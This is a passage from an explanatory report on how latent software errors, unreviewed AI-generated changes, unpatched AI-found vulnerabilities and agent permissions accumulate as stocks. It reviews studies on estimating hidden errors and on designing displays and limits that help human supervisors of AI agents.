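Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week with an average of 0.2 latent errors each, and finds and fixes 5% of its accumulated errors every week. Twenty errors enter each week, so the stock settles at 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400, like the water in the leaking-tap example. Then the team starts using AI, which triples the number of changes and halves the errors in each. Now 30 errors enter each week (300 × 0.1), and the stock rises toward 600, reaching about 526 after 20 weeks.

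The team's bug chart doesn't show this at first. In the first week with AI, the team finds 20 errors (5% of 400), the same as before. Bugs found per change drop from 0.2 to 0.07, so the new code looks even better than it is. After 20 weeks, the team is finding 26 bugs a week. The AI's changes have had the same error rate all along, but a manager might think the AI has recently got worse.

To keep the stock at 400, the team could merge 200 changes a week instead of 300, which would still be twice its old output. Or it could find 7.5% of the errors each week instead of 5%.

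### When reviewers can't keep up

The 5% rate holds only if the team does more searching as the code grows. Suppose instead that the code starts out as the equivalent of 10,000 changes, and reviewers have time to recheck 500 changes a week. They recheck 5% of the code each week at the start, but only 2% after a year in which the team adds 300 changes a week. The table compares the two cases.

| Weeks after AI arrives | Latent errors, 5% found weekly | Found that week | Latent errors, fixed review time | Found that week |
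|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 20 | 526 | 26 | 611 | 19 |
| 52 | 585 | 29 | 965 | 19 |

With fixed review time, the bug chart stays flat for the whole year while the number of latent errors more than doubles. Reviewers look at the same amount of code each week, and that code has about as many errors per change as before, so they find about as many. But they leave much more code unreviewed, and the number of latent errors keeps growing by about 11 a week for as long as the code grows at this rate.

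Most teams are probably somewhere in between, because automated tests can check all of the code every time it changes, while people can't.

### The rework cycle

People who model large projects have long treated undetected errors as a stock. *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993) describes a project as a flow of tasks from "to be done" to "done". Some finished tasks contain mistakes, and these go into a pool that Cooper calls undiscovered rework. Ordinary progress reports count them as done. Later work or testing reveals most of them, sometimes after months or years, and they return to "to be done". Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built models of this kind for software projects at MIT in the 1980s.

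A companion article by Cooper gives the example of a project that a company reports as 90% complete when only 70% of the work is finished. If the project has 100 tasks, 20 of the 90 tasks reported as done need more work. The project then seems stuck at 90% because people are redoing old tasks instead of finishing new ones.

Cooper also points out that later work can copy or build on an undiscovered error, creating more errors. If each undiscovered error in the team's code led to one new error every 100 weeks, the stock would in effect drain at 4% a week instead of 5%, and would level off at 750 errors instead of 600.

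Cooper says the model comes from analysing dozens of complex projects and is numerically accurate. But the article doesn't include the data, and Cooper worked for a consultancy that used such models for its clients. The basic point doesn't depend on the data, though, because any report that counts finished tasks will overstate progress if some of those tasks contain mistakes that nobody has noticed.

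Simple models can also be too optimistic. *Modeling rework cycle* compares several versions and finds that one assuming perfect mixing of defects overestimates a project's final quality. The 5% rule similarly assumes that every latent error is equally likely to be found in any week. In practice, people find the easy errors first, and those that remain are harder to find.

### Warnings and complexity after adopting AI

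Researchers can't count latent errors in real projects, so they count things that programs can detect. Static analysis tools check code without running it and warn about likely problems, such as an unused variable. They can also score how hard code is to follow.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used both measures to study Cursor, an AI code editor. The study compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with changes in 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first two months, the adopters added far more code than they otherwise would have. After that, their output was no longer detectably higher. But the number of warnings stayed higher, by 30% on average, as did complexity, by 42%.

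We would expect this because new code is a flow and the warnings are a stock. The problems introduced by a burst of extra code remain after the burst ends. Someone who saw the pace of work return to normal might assume the problems had gone.

Most of the extra warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for code size, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher. As in the example, the total rises because there are more changes, not because each one is worse. They also estimate that warnings and complexity slow later work, which would eventually reduce the inflow. But warnings would have to increase about fivefold to cancel out Cursor's boost to output, so they think some developers probably also stopped using Cursor.

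A later study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), looked at agents that make changes largely on their own. It found roughly 18% more warnings and 39% higher complexity, according to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026).

### How long the problems last

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected about 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) made with five AI coding tools in 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to identify the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems were still in the latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. The number of surviving problems grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

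A problem's age made little difference to whether it survived. Of the problems introduced less than three months earlier, 21% survived, compared with 23% of those more than nine months old. If developers removed 5% of the remaining problems every week, roughly three quarters of the newest group would survive but at most 14% of the oldest (this report's calculation). So developers seem to remove most problems quickly and leave the rest for a long time. However, the groups come from different periods, and when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about 15% of the problems had been misclassified as surviving or removed.

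The 100,000 figure also leaves out older problems that the AI tools removed. Nearly 90% of the problems were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The AI commits introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817, so they slightly reduced the total number of smells. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on commits by people, so their results don't show whether AI does better or worse than people.

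None of these problems is a latent error in the strict sense, since anyone can find them by running the tool. Some are harmless, and some are false alarms. The tool will also usually miss a change that runs normally but does the wrong thing, such as charging a customer twice. The warnings can help indicate whether latent errors are rising or falling, but not how many there are.

### Does AI-written code have more bugs?

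Counting the bugs that people later fix comes closer to measuring latent errors, but the results conflict. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the merged pull requests from agents needed a verified fix, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for pull requests from people in the same projects.

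*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) points the other way. For each bug fix by a person, it checked who had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But this count could make agents look better than they are, because it leaves out bugs that agents fix themselves. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the code also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes to it.

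Neither method can count errors that nobody has found. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that developers don't modify agents' code sooner than human code, and notes that this could mean either that the code works or that its defects haven't been found yet. If defects in agents' code took longer to surface, more of the later changes to that code should be bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) concludes that the data don't show that agents' code needs more bug fixes.

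So it isn't clear whether an AI-written change has more errors than a human one. The total number of errors also depends on how many changes a team makes. If it makes three times as many, the average number of errors per change must fall by more than two thirds to reduce the inflow of errors.

Figures from the software analytics company Faros AI, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), resemble the misleading chart in the example. Across more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while their bug counts rose by only 9%. Each change may have had far fewer errors, or the teams may not yet have found many of the errors. The bug counts can't show which, because they include only the errors people have found.

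### Reviews fall behind

The same figures show that reviewing a pull request took 91% longer in teams that used AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company after it ordered its developers to use AI to work twice as fast. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, so the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. If output had doubled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed would have risen almost sixfold (calculated here).

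An AI reviewer checked about 84% of the pull requests by then, up from about 19%. The study found no sudden increase in reverted changes or follow-up fixes. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a slow build-up of errors that take months to surface.

Reviewers may also become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who reviewed them repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload, but reviewers might instead have correctly learned which changes they could trust. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing how many errors they missed.

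AI reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem of volume either. In a survey at a multinational company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review had no less trouble keeping up.

### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

AI can also reduce the number of latent errors by finding them. If the team in the example used AI to find 15% of its latent errors each week instead of 5%, the stock would fall from 400 towards 200, even with 30 new errors a week. But the number of bugs on the team's chart would jump from 20 a week to 60 before it came down.

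Something like this may have happened with security flaws in 2026. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) disclosed by notable organisations in June. That was 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic began using its Mythos model to search for vulnerabilities. This jump more likely reflects better searching than a sudden decline in software quality.

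However, a reported vulnerability stays in the code until someone fixes it. Reporting only moves it from the stock of undetected faults to the stock of known but unfixed ones. Anthropic publishes counts of the vulnerabilities it has found with its models in open-source software and reported to each project's maintainers. The table compares the May figures, quoted by Openwall (2026), with those on the November dashboard from Anthropic (2026).

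| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reports waiting for a patch tripled, even though the share patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23 (calculated here).

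Some of the 4,458 don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, and it warns that these may include false positives. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

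Another backlog has formed before the reports go out. Anthropic pays security firms to check what its models find, and calls this human review the rate-limiting step. In early October, the models had found about 29,000 possible vulnerabilities and reviewers had checked about 6,000. By 2 November, less than four weeks later, the totals were 37,966 and 6,376, so the models had added about 9,000 while reviewers checked about 400.

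Stenberg said in an October talk that assessing each report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). If so, better reports may help more than faster programmers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The security company Trail of Bits runs a programme that sends fixes along with reports, and maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of its 2,036 reports, or 23%. The programmes cover different projects and periods, so this is only weak evidence that including fixes helps.

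Organisations may also fix faults faster when they own the code they find them in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, compared with the 629 patches in other people's software. The report's summary doesn't give the number still unfixed.

### Fixes that cause new problems

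Patches can also add latent errors, because they are changes themselves. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organisations were rushing to patch flaws AI had found. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed this patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November, saying that some systems had not come back up as expected.

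Microsoft traced part of its own outage that month to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, so the defect had gone unnoticed for months. Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage, but the case shows how long an error can stay hidden.

A patch can also fail to fix the fault. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, discusses a study in which half of the AI-generated security patches didn't work. If a team merges a patch that doesn't work and closes the report, the fault becomes undiscovered rework, because everyone believes it is gone.

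### Estimating errors that nobody has found

One way to estimate the number of undetected errors is to plant some. Suppose a team secretly adds 50 faults to a test copy of its code, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 90 real ones. They found 60% of the planted faults, so if they also found 60% of the real ones, there were 150 real faults and 60 remain. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, the team will underestimate how many real faults remain.

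Another method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations. Two reviewers check the same code without seeing each other's results. Suppose one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that this reviewer finds about half of all errors. Twenty would then be half of the total, so there are about 40:

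total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Together the reviewers found 32 different errors, so about eight remain.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 of them easy and 50 hard, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and they have 34 in common (32 easy and 2 hard). The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74, which is about a quarter below the true total.

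This is a particular concern with AI reviewers, since two copies of the same model will probably miss similar errors. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agents' pull requests that received a recorded review. Stenberg also lists duplicate reports among curl's problems, since different people run the same tools. When two AI tools produce nearly the same list of errors, a team might conclude that almost none are left to find. A person and an AI tool, or two quite different tools, would make a better pair.

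A team can also estimate how many undetected errors it has from the age of the bugs it finds, since its records usually show when each faulty line entered the code. By Little's law, a team that finds 20 errors a week with an average age of 20 weeks has about 400 undetected errors. But the law assumes a steady state. Twenty weeks after AI arrives in the example, the team finds 26 errors a week, with an average age of only about 17 weeks because so many of them are new. The estimate is then about 450, but the true number is 526 (calculated here). Errors that nobody ever finds are left out of the average, which makes the estimate even lower.

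All three methods tend to undercount, so a team could treat the results as a minimum. Repeating the same method every few months would show whether the stock is growing, provided that the reviewers and tools stay similar.

### Limiting unreviewed changes

Unlike latent errors, unreviewed changes are easy to count, so a team can limit them directly. Suppose agents produce 300 changes a week and people can review 100. If the team merges only reviewed changes, the queue grows by 200 a week. After ten weeks it holds 2,000 changes, and a new one will wait 20 weeks. If the team instead limits the total waiting, not the weekly rate, by stopping the agents whenever the queue reaches 200, no change waits more than about two weeks.

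The drawback of the limit is that the agents can add only 100 changes a week, the same as before AI. To get more out of them, the team has to review faster, for example with smaller changes or better automated tests, or let low-risk changes through without human review. The limit does make the shortage of review capacity visible before the queue is 20 weeks long.

A limit on unreviewed changes also doesn't cap latent errors, because reviewers miss some. It could even make reviews worse, because if work stops until someone clears the queue, reviewers will be under pressure to approve changes quickly. Their approval rates for agents' work are already rising. A team could check whether reviews are getting worse by planting a few faults in the changes awaiting review, counting how many reviewers miss, and removing those before the code goes into use.

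He and colleagues suggest building a limit into the coding tools. A tool would offer fewer or less ambitious suggestions once a project's complexity or number of warnings passed a threshold, so developers would have to clean up the code before adding more. The researchers didn't test this, and a threshold based on warnings would miss errors that static analysis can't detect.

Some companies are moving away from human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which prohibit humans from reviewing code. A company that works this way relies entirely on automated checks to find latent errors, so it would need to limit changes that those checks don't cover.

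## What helps people judge accumulation correctly?

A spending cap or a limit on a queue works even if nobody understands how the total grows. But someone has to notice that a stock needs a limit and set it sensibly, and many stocks have none. Researchers have therefore tried to improve people's judgement with courses, short lessons and different displays.

### A half-semester course

In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested an introductory course at MIT. Each student got one of the eight graphs of people entering and leaving a store and drew a graph of the number of people inside. In 2007, 282 students did this on the first day. In 2008, 166 students did it in the ninth of eleven sessions, after the course had covered stocks and flows in two sessions, some textbook chapters and one assignment.

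| | First day (2007) | Ninth session (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drawings, all graphs | 46% | 25% |
| Gap between the flows is constant | 21% | 15% |
| Gap changes in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Gap changes direction or follows a curve | 64% | 41% |
| Drawings that were wrong and copied a flow | 33% | 13% |

The last row again uses the loose definition of copying, which counts upside-down copies. By that definition, 21 of the 166 students still relied on the correlation heuristic. The S-shaped inflow was still the hardest, with 60% of drawings wrong, down from 81% the year before.

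The two columns describe different students, but both groups had similar backgrounds and the same teacher. A bigger concern is that the 2008 students had already answered the usual store questions on the first day, just before Sterman introduced stocks and flows. When they saw a store again a few weeks later, they may have recognised it as a stock problem. Sterman asks whether students would do so in everyday life, where nothing prompts them, and whether the improvement lasts, but the experiment didn't test either question.

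Pala and Vennix (2005) found less consistent effects in a 13-week course, as reported in Phuah's *Can people learn behaviours of stock and flow using their ability*. On the store task, the share of students who correctly identified the minute when the most people were in the store rose from 38% to 60%, and the share who identified the minute with the fewest rose from 27% to 45%. But the average score on the factory task fell from 81% to 73%. On a climate task, scores rose from 71% to 76% for carbon dioxide but fell from 31% to 24% for temperature.

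Students took the same tasks before and after the course, so they may have done better on the store task partly because they remembered it. A comparison group from a research methods course improved less, but its members differed in age and hadn't been randomly assigned. Memory should have helped with the factory task too, but scores on that task fell. Learning to find the minute when a store is fullest evidently doesn't guarantee progress on a problem with a delay.

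Much shorter teaching may help as well. Kainz and Ossimitz (2002) gave students a 90-minute crash course. Before the course, 19% solved a problem about a parking lot. Four weeks after it, 67% solved a similar problem about a hospital. Sterman objects that only 64 of the 94 students took the second test and that the weaker ones may have dropped out. But even if all 30 missing students had taken it and failed, 46% of the original group would have passed (calculated here). Sterman also objects that students may have remembered the nearly identical questions, which is harder to rule out.

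### Short lessons

Phuah compared two lessons, each of which took less than an hour including the tests. Social science students at the University of Bergen drew the number of people in a supermarket for three graphs, took one of the lessons or neither, and then did the same for three more graphs.

One lesson guided students through each graph by asking which flow was larger, whether the number inside was rising or falling, and whether that change was speeding up, slowing down or steady. The other had them calculate the number inside minute by minute, compare the result with their earlier drawing and explain in writing why the two differed. Phuah hoped students would remember the principle after seeing that their calculations contradicted their guess.

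| Lesson | Students | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 17% | 25% |
| Running totals | 16 | 21% | 46% |
| Guided questions | 14 | 19% | 69% |

Students who got the guided questions improved significantly more than those who got no lesson (p = 0.01), while those who practised running totals did not (p = 0.22). But a real benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small, and the final scores after the two lessons don't clearly differ (p is about 0.08, calculated here). Some students skipped the written explanations, which were the point of the running-total lesson. Even after the guided questions, 57% of students got the last graph, where the gap between the flows gradually closes, wrong. The new graphs were also mirror images of the practice ones, and students saw them within minutes.

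Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, had people learn by comparing problems. In their first experiment, 63 people worked through two problems, one about a bank account and one about a water tank, wrote down what they had in common, and then did the store task. When the money and water rose and then fell, as the number in the store does, 66% found the fullest minute and 72% the emptiest. When the practice stocks followed a different pattern, 42% and 39% did. (The first of these differences has a p-value of about 0.06, calculated here, although Gonzalez and Wong report it as below 0.05.)

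Most of the gain came from 20 people whose practice graphs were nearly identical to the store graph. The instructions had already pointed out when inflow exceeded outflow, so these people could reuse the answer. Another 12 people practised on graphs with the same pattern but different numbers and a different length. Of these, 50% found the minute when the store was fullest and 58% the minute when it was emptiest, compared with 46% for each among people whose practice problems neither shared the pattern nor looked like the store task.

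In the second experiment, with 83 people, practising on the same pattern made little difference overall. Of those who did, 64% found each of the two minutes, compared with 61% and 56% of the others. Gonzalez and Wong emphasise that it helped people who had drawn the practice stocks incorrectly. Eight of 12 such people found the fullest minute, compared with 3 of 13 who had practised on other patterns. This evidence is weak because it comes from 25 people, and those who had drawn the stocks correctly showed no such benefit. Everyone in both experiments compared two problems, so neither experiment tested whether comparing is better than no practice.

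Getting people to think harder seems to help only a little. In *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?*, Baghaei Lakeh and Ghaffarzadegan (2015) tested 400 people and found that answering an analytical question just before the store task marginally increased their chances of getting the stock questions right. Students who enjoy hard thinking use less heuristic reasoning, but a prompt to think analytically doesn't replace knowing what to think about.

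### Watching a working system

In the blood sugar study, Gonzalez and colleagues showed all 399 participants a video between two problems. For five or six minutes, a narrator controlled a simulated water tank, entering a flow for each of ten periods and explaining how to reach the target level. The fairest test of the video compares people who got a problem before it with others who got the same problem after it. Errors are in the study's units, on a scale from 0 to 200.

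| Problem | Exactly right, before video | Exactly right, after video | Average error, before | Average error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar rising, set insulin | 21% | 22% | 14 too high | 13 too high |
| Blood sugar rising, set soda | 9% | 23% | 12 too low | 15 too low |
| Blood sugar falling, set insulin | 17% | 28% | 19 too high | 7 too high |
| Blood sugar falling, set soda | 9% | 9% | 61 too low | 48 too low |

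Across the four problems, the share of exact answers rose from 14% to 21% (calculated here). Everyone saw a video, so practice alone could explain the gain, and Gonzalez and colleagues don't attribute it solely to the video.

The video also didn't stop people from treating insulin as good and soda as bad, and they still set too much insulin and too little soda. The correlation heuristic can't explain all of this. When blood sugar was rising, copying its shape would have led people to set too much soda, but on average they set too little. When it was falling, copying its shape and avoiding soda both led people to set too little soda, and the error was by far the largest in this case.

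This could matter for supervising AI agents. Granting fewer permissions sounds cautious and merging more code sounds productive, so a supervisor may approve of the flow without checking how the stock is changing. This is an inference from a study that used a health problem and did not involve supervision.

### Showing totals or showing changes

A display that shows the stock itself spares people from calculating it. In *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio ran six experiments in which people saw the same data either as totals or as changes.

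In the first, 100 people saw either the total number of private-sector jobs in the United States from 2007 to 2013 or the number gained or lost each month. During Barack Obama's first year as president, the country lost jobs more and more slowly, so the total fell while the line for monthly changes rose. Among people who saw totals, 60% said that Obama had made the economy worse that year and 24% said he had made it better. Among those who saw monthly changes, 8% said worse and 66% said better.

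The second experiment, with 200 people, had a similar result. Ratings of Obama's effect differed by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale between the two charts, more than the 1.2 points between self-described conservatives and liberals. The third also asked about Obama's second year, when the total was rising and monthly gains were steady. This time the totals made a better impression. Of the people who saw them, 80% said the economy had improved, compared with 58% of those who saw changes. People seem to judge by the slope of whichever line they see.

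The other three experiments asked for forecasts. The fifth, with 605 people, is the most relevant to supervisors because it checked whether people had understood the data. They saw yearly totals, yearly changes or both side by side, reported the last two totals and the change between them, and forecast the next total. In one of the patterns, the total had been rising by less each year, like the permissions in the opening example. These are the forecasts from people who read that pattern correctly:

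| Display | Total will rise | No change | Total will fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Changes | 25% | 34% | 41% |

Misreading the chart made the difference larger but didn't cause all of it. Among all participants, including those who misread the data, 96% forecast a rise when shown totals and 15% when shown changes. Describing the data before forecasting didn't remove the difference.

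The sixth experiment found the same effect with tables of numbers. It also showed that totals are easier to read than changes. People described totals correctly 91% of the time in a table and 65% in a graph, compared with 68% and 20% for changes.

Spiller and colleagues don't conclude that totals are better. The data don't determine what happens next, and someone who expects the yearly gains to keep shrinking and become losses could reasonably forecast a fall. There is also no correct rating of a president's effect on the economy.

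But many of a supervisor's questions have a correct answer. A supervisor needs the total to judge whether the agents hold more permissions than company policy allows, and the change to judge whether a new approval rule has slowed the growth. Showing both figures side by side won't ensure that people use the right one for each question.

### Displays for plant operators

Operators of power stations and chemical plants have a similar difficulty. Traditional control rooms gave them the necessary readings, but they had to work out how the readings were related. Vicente and Rasmussen (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, proposed an approach called ecological interface design to reduce that work.

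The approach distinguishes three ways of controlling a system: responding automatically to what you see, following a learned rule, and reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. A good display supports all three but doesn't force people to reason when the task doesn't require it. For example, a gauge lets people read a tank's level directly instead of having to reason it out from charts of its inflow and outflow.

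An ecological display also shows how the readings relate. For a tank, the main relation is the mass balance, meaning the amount of water changes by what flows in minus what flows out. A designer could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, on the same scale. If the upper bar is longer, the level should be rising, so a falling level means the tank has a leak or a sensor is wrong.

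The same check would work for permissions. If the number of active permissions rises by more than the number granted minus the number revoked, the agents have gained access some other way, as happened when Amazon mistakenly widened a set of permissions it maintained.

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) tested the approach on DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. Experts and novices watched the plant on one of two displays, diagnosed what had happened and recalled the plant's state. One display showed only physical variables, while the other also showed what the parts were for and how they worked together. Vicente concluded that the second display supported problem solving better because it was closer to how experts think about the plant.

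In a later six-month experiment, reported in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people started up, adjusted and shut down a new version of the simulation and dealt with any faults. Those using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner than those using a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments, though individuals differed substantially.

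These experiments compared whole displays, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the mass balance. The participants in the longer experiment also had months of practice controlling the plant themselves, unlike a supervisor who glances at a chart once a week.

### A display for supervising agents

For the permissions, spending and code examples, a supervisor's display could show four things: the level of the stock, both of its flows, the time left until it reaches a limit, and the age of what is in it. If the net flow stays constant,

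time left = (limit − level) ÷ net flow

The table applies this to three of the earlier examples. The limits of 500 permissions and 3,000 changes are invented.

| | Permissions, just after grants are halved | Spending, just after the daily cost is halved | Unreviewed changes, after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 390 in force | $20,000 spent | 2,000 waiting |
| Inflow | 10 a week | $1,000 a day | 300 a week |
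| Outflow | 5 a week | None | 100 a week |
| Time left | 22 weeks until 500 | 10 days until $30,000, with 20 days left in the month | 5 weeks until 3,000 |
| Age | Half are over 13 weeks old | Cost data may be a day old | The oldest has waited about 7 weeks |

The time left makes it obvious that the money will run out ten days too soon, which a chart of daily costs hides.

An estimate of time left is reliable only if the flows stay constant. In the example of agents that start faster than they finish, dividing the money left on day 12 by that day's cost gives an estimate that the budget will last until day 18. It actually runs out a day earlier because the daily cost keeps growing. Recalculating every day would correct the error.

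The age of accumulated items can reveal a change that their total doesn't show. Suppose the five permissions revoked each week are always recent ones. At week 26, half of the 390 permissions in force are more than 13 weeks old. By week 52, the total has grown by only a third, to 520, but seven in eight are more than 13 weeks old (calculated here). If the company hasn't reviewed these older permissions, it has reason to ask whether the agents still use them. The age of each dollar spent doesn't matter, so a spending display could instead show the age of the cost data and how long each agent has been running.

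The parts of this display have different amounts of evidence behind them:

- **Level:** Spiller and colleagues showed that people read totals more accurately than changes. In Dutt and Gonzalez's tank game, people who could see the level learned to control it, but only with practice.
- **Both flows:** The store experiments show that flows alone aren't enough. Combining them with the level is an inference from plant displays and from the fifth experiment by Spiller and colleagues, which showed only the net change.
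- **Time left and age:** These follow from arithmetic. None of the experiments described here tested whether they improve anyone's decisions.

The format may matter too. Separate bars or pictures for each period seem to work somewhat better than continuous lines, and with a plain sentence such as "The total is rising by five a week", readers wouldn't have to apply the rule themselves. But highlighting the difference between births and deaths didn't help people find when a village was largest, so the net flow shouldn't be the most prominent number.

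A company could test the display by showing some supervisors only the flows and others the full display, then asking both groups when the stock will reach its limit and what they would do about it. It should score their answers rather than ask whether they like the display.

### Teaching, showing or limiting

No experiment described here compares teaching people about accumulation with showing them the level or limiting the stock automatically, but the three approaches depend on different things.

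Of these approaches, only teaching prepares people for a stock nobody has thought to measure. But a quarter of the MIT students still got the drawings wrong after several weeks, and Sterman doubts that short commercial workshops would help much. Phuah's results are more encouraging about brief lessons, at least for graphs that people see immediately afterwards. Teaching also relies on people remembering to apply the rule while busy with something else.

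People can use a display of the level without relying on memory or understanding much, but someone has to look at it and act in time. If an agent gets stuck in an expensive loop on Saturday night, a hard cap will limit the spending even if nobody checks until Monday morning, whereas a course or a good chart won't help until then.

Automatic limits such as expiry dates, spending caps and limits on unreviewed work therefore make the most sense where a stock can do damage before anyone checks it, or where many people add to it and nobody is responsible for the total. But they also stop useful work, and they still depend on someone understanding accumulation, because it is easy to limit the wrong thing. For example, a company that caps new permissions at 10 a week has limited only the inflow, so the total can keep growing.

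It may therefore be more useful to train the few people who design the limits and displays than to train everyone who uses them. Designers could start by asking Phuah's three questions about each quantity that agents add to: which flow is larger, which way the total is moving, and whether that movement is speeding up or slowing down.

Latent errors in code are the hardest case. A team can't display or cap their true number, so someone on the team has to understand that errors can build up while the bug chart stays flat.
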